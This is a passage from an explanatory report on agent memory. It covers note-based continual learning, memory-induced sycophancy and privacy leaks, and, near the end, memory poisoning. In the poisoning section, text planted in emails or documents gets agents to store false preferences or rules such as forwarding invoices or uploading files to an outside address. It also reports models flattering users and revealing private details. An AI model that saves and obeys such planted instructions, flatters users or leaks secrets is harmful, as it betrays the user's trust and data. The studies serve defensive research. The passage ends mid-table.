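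Even with these instructions, notes didn't measurably help with new types of puzzles, but training the weights of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did. Lenton and colleagues mostly used small models and the easiest of the three ARC editions. Some of prime-agent's skills also failed to load, which may have hurt its performance.

### Agents that never start afresh

In many real jobs, old files, half-finished work and earlier mistakes carry over from one task to the next, along with notes. Romain Froger and colleagues studied this in *No Reset*, a paper under review in late 2026. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that they turned two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks with no reset between them. Agents that did well on separate tasks became less reliable as context, files and errors accumulated. Training them on whole sequences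 helped, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of tasks. Voss gives no scores, so it's hard to say how large either effect was.

One possible reason is that agents stop checking their work. In the long data-analysis sessions of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents took on average 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than at the beginning, and relied more on what they had already built. When the researchers reset the agents' working environment partway through, accuracy rose on tasks that had been going badly and fell on those going well. Some of this may be chance, because a task that goes unusually badly in one run tends to go better in the next even without a reset. Still, it's plausible that starting again helps when the existing work is full of errors.

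*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports more favorable results. Five agents worked through a series of research tasks, with and without what they had kept from earlier ones. With it, all five made faster progress on average, mainly because they found a first working solution sooner, but their final results weren't consistently better. After the researchers accounted for the head start and the quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage, so in this study memory didn't make the agents better at improving a solution once they had one. An earlier start is still valuable if an agent's time is expensive.

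### What customers report

Companies that use Anthropic's Managed Agents report much larger improvements. When Anthropic announced the memory feature, it said that the Japanese internet company Rakuten had cut first-pass errors by 97%. The legal AI company Harvey reported a sixfold improvement, according to jc-aiwiki's unofficial notes on a talk Anthropic gave in May 2026.

These numbers come from real work, but they are weaker evidence than the tests. Without running the same agent on the same tasks with its memory wiped, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from memory. A company that adds memory may also rewrite its instructions or switch to a newer model around the same time, and Anthropic says its latest models are more discerning about what to save. A sixfold improvement can mean going from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. Anthropic also has good reason to present its most successful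 customers, so companies that got nothing out of memory are unlikely to appear in its talks.

The reports could still be accurate. Many business tasks vary far less from one run to the next than those in Continual Learning Bench, and agents in Continual-ARC made large savings once they had a good method for a recurring task. A company can test whether memory helps its own agent by running a sample of tasks twice, once with the memory store attached and once without it.

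## Can written notes replace the learning a human employee does?

The tests in the previous section ran for between a dozen and a few hundred tasks. Employees learn their jobs over years, and many are of little use for the first few months. An agent that takes over such a job has to learn it too. With its weights fixed, it can carry what it learns from one session to the next only as text. People who work on AI disagree about whether such notes can ever be enough.

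### The saxophone argument

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that written notes can't replace this learning. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked. In his view, employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve a little each time they practise.

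Patel's example is a child learning the saxophone, who blows, listens to the sound and adjusts. He then imagines a teacher who sends her away after her first mistake and writes down what went wrong as instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from them. When that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel thinks no child would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

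Much of what a saxophonist learns is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't fully put into words. A player can hear that a note is flat and correct it with her lips, but others can't learn to make that movement from a description alone.

Patel also describes two failures from his own work. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code would also often undo an improvement they had worked hard on, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

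These failures support a narrower conclusion than the saxophone example does. The model had learned Patel's style from his rewritten paragraphs, which a memory system could save word for word and show it again next week. One more sentence in the summary might have preserved the improvement. In both cases the software saved the wrong things, which is a fixable fault in the writer, W.

The analogy also depends on the reader not yet knowing how to play. A professional saxophonist can play an unfamiliar piece from sheet music, which is a set of written instructions. Notes work well when the reader already has the skill and only needs to know how to apply it to a particular task, and a language model learns many skills in training.

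Patel's second example is harder to answer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher there said this was a textbook problem that a model could easily be trained to solve. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the laboratory's next small task. A person learns such tasks from a few corrections, and he thinks most jobs involve a hundred of these tasks a day.

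In a reply printed under the June essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job matters but thought Patel had overstated the difference between people and machines. He argued that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning (training by reward). Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. He also guessed that some simple extra training would enable models to do Patel's podcast tasks, and that other problems, such as getting confused, kept them from doing most useful work.

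### Letta's case for text

Two copies of one model can act like different agents if they have different text in their context windows. Letta builds its case for notes on this. It describes an agent as a pair (θ, C), where θ is the weights and C is the context. Research on continual learning, which means learning that goes on after deployment, has traditionally looked for ways to update the weights:

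(θ, C) → (θ′, C)

Letta proposes to update the context:

(θ, C) → (θ, C′)

Either way, the aim is to keep the agent's total errors low over a long series of tasks. By this definition, the agent has learned if it does better on later tasks with C′ than with C.

Whether updating notes counts as learning is partly a matter of wording, but updating notes instead of a model's weights has practical consequences. A person can read the updated notes and correct them, and a developer can restore the earlier version if the agent gets worse. When a company switches to a newer model, it can keep the notes but loses whatever its agent learned in the old model's weights. This is a strong argument for notes, because companies release better models every few months. Notes can also record a user's one-sentence explanation of what was wrong with a report, whereas reinforcement learning usually reduces an attempt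 to a single score.

Models can learn a surprising amount from text. Letta cites models trained only on writing from before 1930 that learned to program in Python, a language from 1991, from the context window alone. But a programming language involves very little tacit knowledge, since people designed it to be written down.

Letta has a commercial interest in this view too, but in its later post it concedes a good deal to Patel. It says that memories become generic after repeated rewriting or are too specific to reuse, and that agents remain far worse than people at learning from feedback. Letta blames training, which rewards a model for finishing its current task but not for writing notes that would help it later.

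The post's proposed remedy is a "memory model" that specializes in writing notes. In training, an agent would use these notes to work through a series of tasks, and the memory model would be rewarded for how well the agent did. The lessons would still be text, but the memory model would learn in its weights how to write them. Letta is developing such models itself, and the post includes no results for them.

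### Engram's case for weights

Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, told Sequoia Capital in an interview that they train a model for each team on its documents and conversations to put the team's knowledge into the model's weights. They do much of this training with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model.

They also argue that an agent that relies on notes uses more tokens because it rereads the same files for each question, even when colleagues ask the same thing. Biderman says a trained model can answer some questions in 100 tokens where the best frontier models would use 100,000.

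They also argue that an agent can find a note only if it knows to look for it. Lin's example is an employee who hears what a colleague is researching and remembers something related that nobody asked about. She thinks such associations can happen only in weights. That fits the retrieval failures described earlier, such as the picnic request that didn't bring up the hay fever. But "only" seems too strong, because a model can connect two facts when both are in its context window, although getting them both there is the hard part.

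Biderman and Lin have a company to promote, and they give no test results in the interview. They don't want to get rid of notes. Biderman compares them to the sticky notes on a person's desk, and says nobody yet knows which knowledge belongs in the model's weights and which belongs outside them.

Training a model on new material can damage what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, discussed this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September 2026 episode of Patel's podcast. He said that models start to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates for a single company or task, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the episode. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

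Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so he too has a commercial interest.

A provider with many customers also has to decide whose data goes into which weights. If it trains one model on everyone's conversations, one customer's secrets may reach another. If it trains separate weights for each customer, it has to store them all and retrain them whenever it adopts a new base model. Engram needs direct access to the weights, which is easiest with open models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a customer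 may have to accept a less capable model to get one trained on its own data.

Weights are also harder to inspect than notes. To check whether they contain the second-signature rule, the firm would have to ask the model many questions and judge from the answers, then repeat this after each update. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says people trust today's AI partly because the weights don't change, so what worked yesterday should work today.

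### What the heads of the labs say

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is necessary. *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), a summary of his February interview with Patel, reports his view that long context windows and skills trained in advance can replace learning on the job. He thinks a sufficiently capable model could do Patel's video editing once it can use a computer reliably. Amodei has also said that nobody knows yet whether continual learning is needed, and that leaving it out might even be a way to make AI systems safe.

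Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, seems to disagree. Biderman reports that Hassabis clearly told a Sequoia event that memory and continual learning need new breakthroughs. This account is second-hand, and Biderman's company depends on the claim being true. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel in late 2025.

Amodei's own company provides some support for his view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. So a model can take over a growing share of a difficult job without learning it the way a new employee would. But this is a favorable case, because AI researchers do most of their work in text and code and can often check a result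 by running a program.

### A year of office work in tokens

Amodei's position depends partly on how much experience fits in a context window. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel himself presents the optimistic case that if new employees need six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold those six months of experience in its window.

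A rough estimate is possible. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour on average. Assume also an eight-hour day, 230 working days a year, and four tokens for every three words:

2,000 × 8 × 230 = 3.68 million words

3.68 million × 4/3 ≈ 4.9 million tokens

A year of work would fill a one-million-token context window almost five times. The first window would be full after 47 working days, or a little over nine weeks.

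The rate of 2,000 words is an average over a person's whole life, and the rate in offices is probably higher. Someone who spends two hours a day in meetings, at 150 words a minute, and two hours reading, at 200 words a minute, takes in 42,000 words a day. Agents produce far more text than that. Biderman expects that people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day.

| Assumption | Tokens per working day | Tokens per year | One-million-token windows |
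|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words an hour for eight hours | 21,000 | 4.9 million | 5 |
| Two hours of meetings and two of reading | 56,000 | 12.9 million | 13 |
| Work with agents that generates ten million tokens a day | 10 million | 2.3 billion | 2,300 |

So even six months of a person's office work doesn't fit in a context window today, though the first two cases are close enough that larger windows might soon hold them. But somebody would have to discard nearly all of the agents' own output to make it fit.

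Even if the text fit in the context window, the model might not be able to use it. Patel quotes Amodei's explanation that performance may drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel also doubts that a provider could keep storing an ever-growing context for every user. He argues that people generalize well partly because they have to compress what they learn.

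The agent doesn't need the complete transcript. If a tenth of the text in the first row mattered later, it would need to keep about 490,000 tokens for the year, or half a context window. But it would have to choose that tenth before it knew what the later tasks were.

The estimate also counts only words. It leaves out the dots on the biologist's slides and the look on a client's face when she hears the price. Recording those as video would fill the context window much faster.

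### What notes can carry

People who disagree on this question are often thinking of different parts of a job, so it helps to divide what an employee knows into facts, procedures, judgement and practised skill.

Notes are the best place for facts about a firm. If the threshold for requiring a second signature rises to 10,000 euros, someone can update one line in the notes. Biderman himself says that facts that keep changing are hard to train into a model's weights. Human employees also look up such facts.

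Written notes also work for procedures. The largest savings in Continual-ARC came when agents stored tested scripts and reused them. In *Our Bitter Lesson About Work*, Zinner (2026) describes doing something similar in an office. He kept correcting Claude's slides in the same ways, so he turned the corrections into instructions, added the company template and a presentation he liked, and tested the result until it worked. Some of the instructions captured his own taste, which many people would have called tacit. This is only one person's account (with a bot credited as co-author), and his colleagues' slides have lately become much better too, apparently without any such instructions. Newer models may simply be better at making slides, in which case his notes made up for a weakness that training has since fixed.

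Judgement is harder to pass on. The biologist could write down a rule (a made-up example is that true macrophages look grainier in her laboratory's slides) and save twenty labelled pictures for comparison. A model that is already good with images might then get the clear cases right. But the laboratory needs her for the borderline cases, and she may not be able to explain how she decides those. Notes probably convey judgement best through worked examples with reasons attached, but a memory system tends to lose these when it condenses a session into a sentence.

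Notes can't create a practised skill. Reading a page about film editing doesn't give someone a sense of when to cut. A model needs this kind of knowledge in its weights, but it doesn't always have to learn it on the job. AI companies already train models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, and every customer gets those skills at once. Skills that only one workplace needs would still have to be learned on the job, because no AI company will train a model in them in advance.

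Much of the dispute is about the size of that remainder. Patel thinks people badly underrate it. Amodei's view holds only if it is small or a model can easily pick it up from a long context. Neither offers a measurement. The remainder surely varies by job, and is probably larger for a video editor with one demanding client than for a bookkeeper who uses standard software. As a rule of thumb, notes can replace whatever an employee could pass on to a successor in a thorough handover document and a folder of good examples.

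### What this means for forecasts

In 2025, Patel thought that automating most jobs would take a while if notes weren't enough and people had to invent something better. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also thought that if AI progress stopped altogether, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In December he expected an early version of continual learning within a year, and human-level learning five to ten years after that.

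An author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied to the June essay that this was their only serious disagreement, and put the date for even odds at the end of 2028. They reasoned that AI able to write code better than people would speed up AI research, so the missing ability would arrive sooner. In the scenario itself, the company uses a clumsy interim solution, training its model on new data from the job every week and later every day. O'Neill and the others on Patel's September panel expected something similar. They thought new versions of a model would come out weekly, then daily, then hourly, until continual learning was in effect no longer a problem.

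In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, and he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that are easy to check.

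He hasn't changed his mind about what today's models lack. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. The two views are compatible because notes may be a poor substitute for learning, and AI researchers, whether people or models, may still find a good one soon.

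If Amodei or Letta is right, most jobs need no such discovery. The date of automation then depends on how quickly models, context windows and note-taking improve, and it could come early even if AI research doesn't speed up. If Engram is right, someone has to train a model for each team, so automation would probably spread from one workplace to the next, starting with those that keep good records.

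Current forecasts differ widely. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, who give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, said on the September panel that AI might surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that researcher Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, though he gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

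These forecasts don't all describe the same event, and they now depend more on whether AI speeds up its own development than on how well notes work. The dispute over notes matters most if that acceleration doesn't happen. In that case, Patel's reasons for expecting a slow 2030s would largely still apply.

Even an AI that could do most jobs might not take them over quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory advance will suddenly put everyone out of work. Patel was impatient with this kind of argument in 2025, writing that a model that learned like a person would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee because it could read the firm's entire Slack history in minutes. If he is right, then where companies still prefer to hire people, their preference suggests that written notes do not yet replace the learning a human employee does.

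## How does memory change the way an assistant treats its user?

An assistant with memory may know as much about its user as someone who has worked with them for years, yet lack that person's sense of what not to bring up. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes the experience of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. When the couple separated, he mentioned it so that the chatbot would leave her out of a trip he was planning. After that, the chatbot kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a frustrating day at work, it again linked his stress to the divorce. He objected, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

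The chatbot's memory was correct and up to date, so the problem is relevance rather than stale facts. If the software adds the divorce to a question about a calendar, the model often fails to recognize that the divorce is irrelevant.

Memory can also make an assistant too agreeable. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when the facts don't justify it. Without memory, a model can only agree with what the user says in the current conversation, but with a remembered profile it can also cater to the user's recorded opinions and self-image, even when the user asks a neutral question.

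### Memories that intrude

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 18 models. Each of its 500 tests combines a question with 4 to 16 short memories about an invented user, all in the context window. In 200 tests, some memories come from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. In another 200, the memories contain a belief or self-image, and the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 can't be answered well without using a memory, so a model can't get top marks by ignoring the memories.

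| Model | Irrelevant memory distorts the answer | Answer defers to a stored belief | Helpful memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, and in the first two kinds of test a model failed if even one of its three answers was bad. The figures therefore don't mean that memories spoil half of all conversations. They are more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly all the helpful memories and was still well below the median for intrusions, so a model can limit intrusions without ignoring helpful memories.

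The content of the memories affects how often they intrude on answers. Intrusions became 2 to 12 times rarer when the researchers gave each question the memories from a different test. Models often failed when a memory and a question shared a phrase or a broad theme. The worst combination was memories of school and other formative experiences with questions about health.

Del Rosario could see what was happening, but users can't always. Hindustan Times also describes a hypothetical user who once mentions being stressed about money and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot recommends better-paid jobs over ones that might suit the user better, without saying which memory it used. This kind of intrusion may well do more harm than a visible one, because the user has no reason to object.

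### Facts about somebody else

Some of the facts an assistant remembers about its user are really about someone else. A parent may ask about ADHD symptoms because of a child, and weeks later get productivity advice for someone who has trouble paying attention. When two people share an account, one may polish a résumé and the other may then get job-search tips. Google has described a similar case, in which its software infers from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that he loves golf, when he only goes there for his son.

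These examples are hypothetical, and Hindustan Times doesn't say how often such mistakes happen. They could happen if the memory writer saves "ADHD" without recording who has it. On a shared account, it may also have no way to identify who is typing.

### Details sent to the wrong person

An irrelevant memory is just annoying in a chat, but it can reveal a secret when the assistant is writing to someone else. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered details and around 46 messages to send to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or an employer. Whether a detail is private depends on the recipient. A diagnosis, for example, belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. GPT-5 judged which details were appropriate from the standpoint of people with three different attitudes to privacy,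 and the study counted only the details on which all three agreed.

Models still disclosed a lot of irrelevant personal information. In a message to a landlord about lease terms, the model mentioned that the sender's nursing license had been suspended. In another, describing symptoms to an emergency room, it mentioned a $3,500 bonus that an employer was withholding.

After one task, GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the details that it should have withheld in at least some messages. After 40 tasks the figure was 9.6%, and when it wrote each message five times, it was 25.1%. If a detail has a probability p of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it gets out at least once in n messages is

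1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message carries an independent 1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is 33%. So even an assistant that keeps a secret 99% of the time will probably reveal it to someone eventually. People rarely send five versions of the same message, so 9.6% is the more realistic figure, but many users will write far more than 40 messages.

GPT-4o disclosed the smallest share of private details over five attempts, 14.8%, but it included only 44% of the details the recipients needed. Claude Sonnet 4 included 59% of the needed details and disclosed 44% of the private ones. Models usually picked the right subject but shared too much about it. For example, in messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included most of the financial details the office needed, along with some it didn't need.

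All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may disclose less private information. A chatbot user can also delete the sentence about the bonus before sending the message, but may not get that chance with an agent that sends email by itself.

### More to agree with

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study led by MIT researchers, used real conversations from 38 students, who each asked a chatbot an average of about 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They counted advice as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

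Each model gave advice with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a model had distilled from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with whole history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
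| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the long history it came from, so length can't be the main reason. The students' personal details may not be the reason either. Models that understood a student's personality better weren't measurably more sycophantic, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, mattered more than its contents. But in a separate test of two models, explanations of policy moved closer to a student's political views only if the model could work out what those views were.

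Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features in commercial chatbots directly, so they built the profiles with a simple method. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, found a smaller effect in the same direction. It used 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement, and counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, while a long, impersonal text lowered it slightly. This last result conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding that even impersonal conversations made some models more agreeable.

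By May 2025, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The lack of evidence was weak reassurance, because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before a release at the time. On 25 April that year, it had released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI explained that each may have contributed.

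### What the memory writer leaves out

Later research has found one reason a memory can be worse than the conversation it came from. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Writer, used invented conversations in which a user holds a mistaken view about science, medicine or morals. The researchers then asked models a question on the same subject and counted how often a model that would otherwise have been right adopted the user's mistake.

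On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time when it had only the memories Mem0 extracted. With Zep, the rate was 18.1%. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5% with Mem0, perhaps because models switch less readily when a question has a textbook answer.

The memory systems tended to save what the user had said and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, whether the assistant had challenged or supported the user's moral view made almost no difference. But when the user accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Users who change their minds therefore have reason to say so before they end the chat.

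Even carefully extracted memories can cause errors. *Memadapter* (2026) tested only memories that were accurate and relevant to the task, and adding them still reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Whenever a correct answer turned into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the memory.

### Newer models, and too much criticism

The newest study, *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac et al., 2026), came from Princeton and Anthropic and tested models including Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In some conversations, an invented user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. In others, the user was upset because soft feedback had let mistakes through, which led, for example, to a failed exam. The model wrote a memory note, then judged work on an unrelated subject in a new session.

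With a note in memory asking for kindness, Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 84% of pairs, up from 52.5% without the note. Effects on mathematics were smaller. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the user's errors with the note, compared with 22% without it.

Notes about soft feedback had the opposite effect. Without these notes, none of the five Claude models tested claimed to find flaws in more than 4% of sound arguments, but with them, Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5% of cases and Fable 5 in 54%. Memory can make assistants more agreeable, but it can also make them far too critical, because the model turns what a user wanted on one bad day into a rule for judging all of that user's work. About 92% of the notes on soft feedback contained such a rule.

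### What users gain

Del Rosario hasn't given up on chatbot memory. He likes that the chatbot remembers his children need car seats on a road trip, and that it reminds him how much he has to deal with. "It feels good to be seen," he says. His mother died two years ago, and the chatbot is sometimes the only thing that has the full picture of his life.

Memory can also correct a model, since it passes on what the user knows as well as the user's mistakes. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations had been right, the stored memories corrected 72 to 87% of the models' wrong answers on moral questions and about 40% of those on science and medicine. An assistant that ignores its memories can also do harm. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the assistant recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts despite a peanut allergy stored in its memory.

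### Do the remedies work?

Google told the Journal users can now block specific information from coming up again while keeping personalization on. Microsoft said users can change or delete individual memories, and OpenAI pointed to an update that improves how ChatGPT finds remembered details. Anthropic declined to comment. The article gives no test results for any of these measures.

Pulipaka and colleagues told models to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary, which reduced both intrusions and sycophancy but also suppressed useful memories. A prompt that asked the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact was better at limiting these problems while keeping useful memories. In Mireshghallah and colleagues' tests, stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary details along with private ones. A request to avoid one topic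 should be easier to follow than these general instructions, though it didn't work for Del Rosario.

He now uses different chatbots for different parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. Separate projects in ChatGPT or Claude can do much the same if the user turns off sharing with general memory. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, though it tried a milder form of separation. It left all the memories in the context window but sorted them under headings such as health and finance. Intrusions fell in all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%. A separate project should do better, because the other memories never reach the model.

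Sorting memories under headings left sycophancy at about 95%. This is unsurprising, since a user's mistaken belief about investing usually belongs under the same heading as a question about investing. Pulipaka and colleagues cut sycophancy from 88% to 14% by admitting only memories that closely resembled the question, but the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97% of the time, which is almost the same as turning memory off.

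By default, Anthropic keeps Claude from saving sensitive topics to memory. If a user turns this filter off, Anthropic shows a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, and if the user turns it back on, Claude deletes those items. The idea is sound, because a model can't disclose what it doesn't have, and GPT-5 disclosed more as Mireshghallah and colleagues added unsuitable details to its memory. But Anthropic's help page gives no figures on how reliably the filter works. The excluded topics don't obviously include a divorce or a suspended license, but they do include allergies, which an assistant ought to remember.

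The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wants to go further for teenagers. It has drafted legislation that would wipe a chatbot's memory between sessions so that the chatbot can't build on a harmful state of mind over time. This would prevent nearly everything described here, but it would also remove all that Del Rosario likes about memory.

Less drastic changes look promising in early tests. Bensal and colleagues substantially reduced sycophancy, with no loss in factual recall, by having the memory system also consider the assistant's replies. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model to judge which details to share with which recipient. After 48 tasks from *CIMemories*, the model had disclosed fewer than 5% of the private details, compared with about 26% before training.

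## Can outsiders plant false memories?

An assistant with persistent memory may remember text written by strangers as well as what its user says. The invoicing assistant reads suppliers' emails and attachments, and the model receives them in the same stream of tokens as the user's request. It can't reliably tell who wrote which part, so it may follow an instruction in a supplier's text as though the user had typed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

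When an agent has no memory, the damage from an attack usually ends with the session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the rule and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context window. This is called memory poisoning, and the attacker only has to succeed once. Ding and colleagues point out that filtering later prompts doesn't repair the damage, because the false memory is already stored.

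*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways outside text can get into the memory store. The text can simply tell the model to save something. Text that doesn't look like a command can also get in, by stating a false fact that fits the developer's general instruction to save whatever seems relevant. When software compacts a long conversation, the summary may include a stranger's claim along with the user's own. An agent that turns finished tasks into reusable procedures may include a step that came from an attacker. In tests on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attacks succeeded. Agents that wrote and read memories more readily were easier to attack.

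### Written, retrieved, used

The most detailed measurements are in *Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, from May 2026. The attacker in that paper controls only the material that comes with the user's request, can't see the memory store, and takes no part in later sessions.

The researchers created 700 pairs, each matching a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was an invented preference, belief or personal detail, such as a favorite brand of drinks. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for example by making it upload exported files to an outside address. The researchers added a reusable attack passage to each document and gave the document to the assistant with an ordinary question. They counted an attempt as a success only if the saved memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

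The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first when the model wrote its own memories and then when a separate program did.

| Model | Personal details, model writes | Agent actions, model writes | Personal details, separate program | Agent actions, separate program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 5.5 |
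| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 54.2 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78.8 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 86.4 | 82.5 |

Sonnet resisted best, especially on agent actions. When it saved nothing, it often told the user it had found a hidden instruction and wouldn't follow it, whereas the other models mostly ignored the instruction without comment. Sonnet's response is more useful because it alerts the user that the document is hostile. The software around a model also matters. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with instructions and document formats modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

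The separate program read only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document, so the false detail had to get into the reply first. This usually lowered the attack's success rate but didn't stop it. That suggests a background process working from old chats, as ChatGPT's now does, isn't safe merely because it runs later.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tested whether false memories already in the store would be retrieved and used. When a later request concerned the same subject, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one at least 90% of the time. Once in the context window, the false memory influenced 42 to 85% of conversations and 60 to 89% of agent tasks, depending on the model.

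Each of those figures leaves out the attempts that failed at an earlier step, so the chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of all three rates. For GPT-5.5 and false personal details, this gives

1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 = 0.58

So an attack that planted its memory every time changed the later conversation 58% of the time. Here are the figures for the five models with combined results, on personal details and related requests:

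| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41% |
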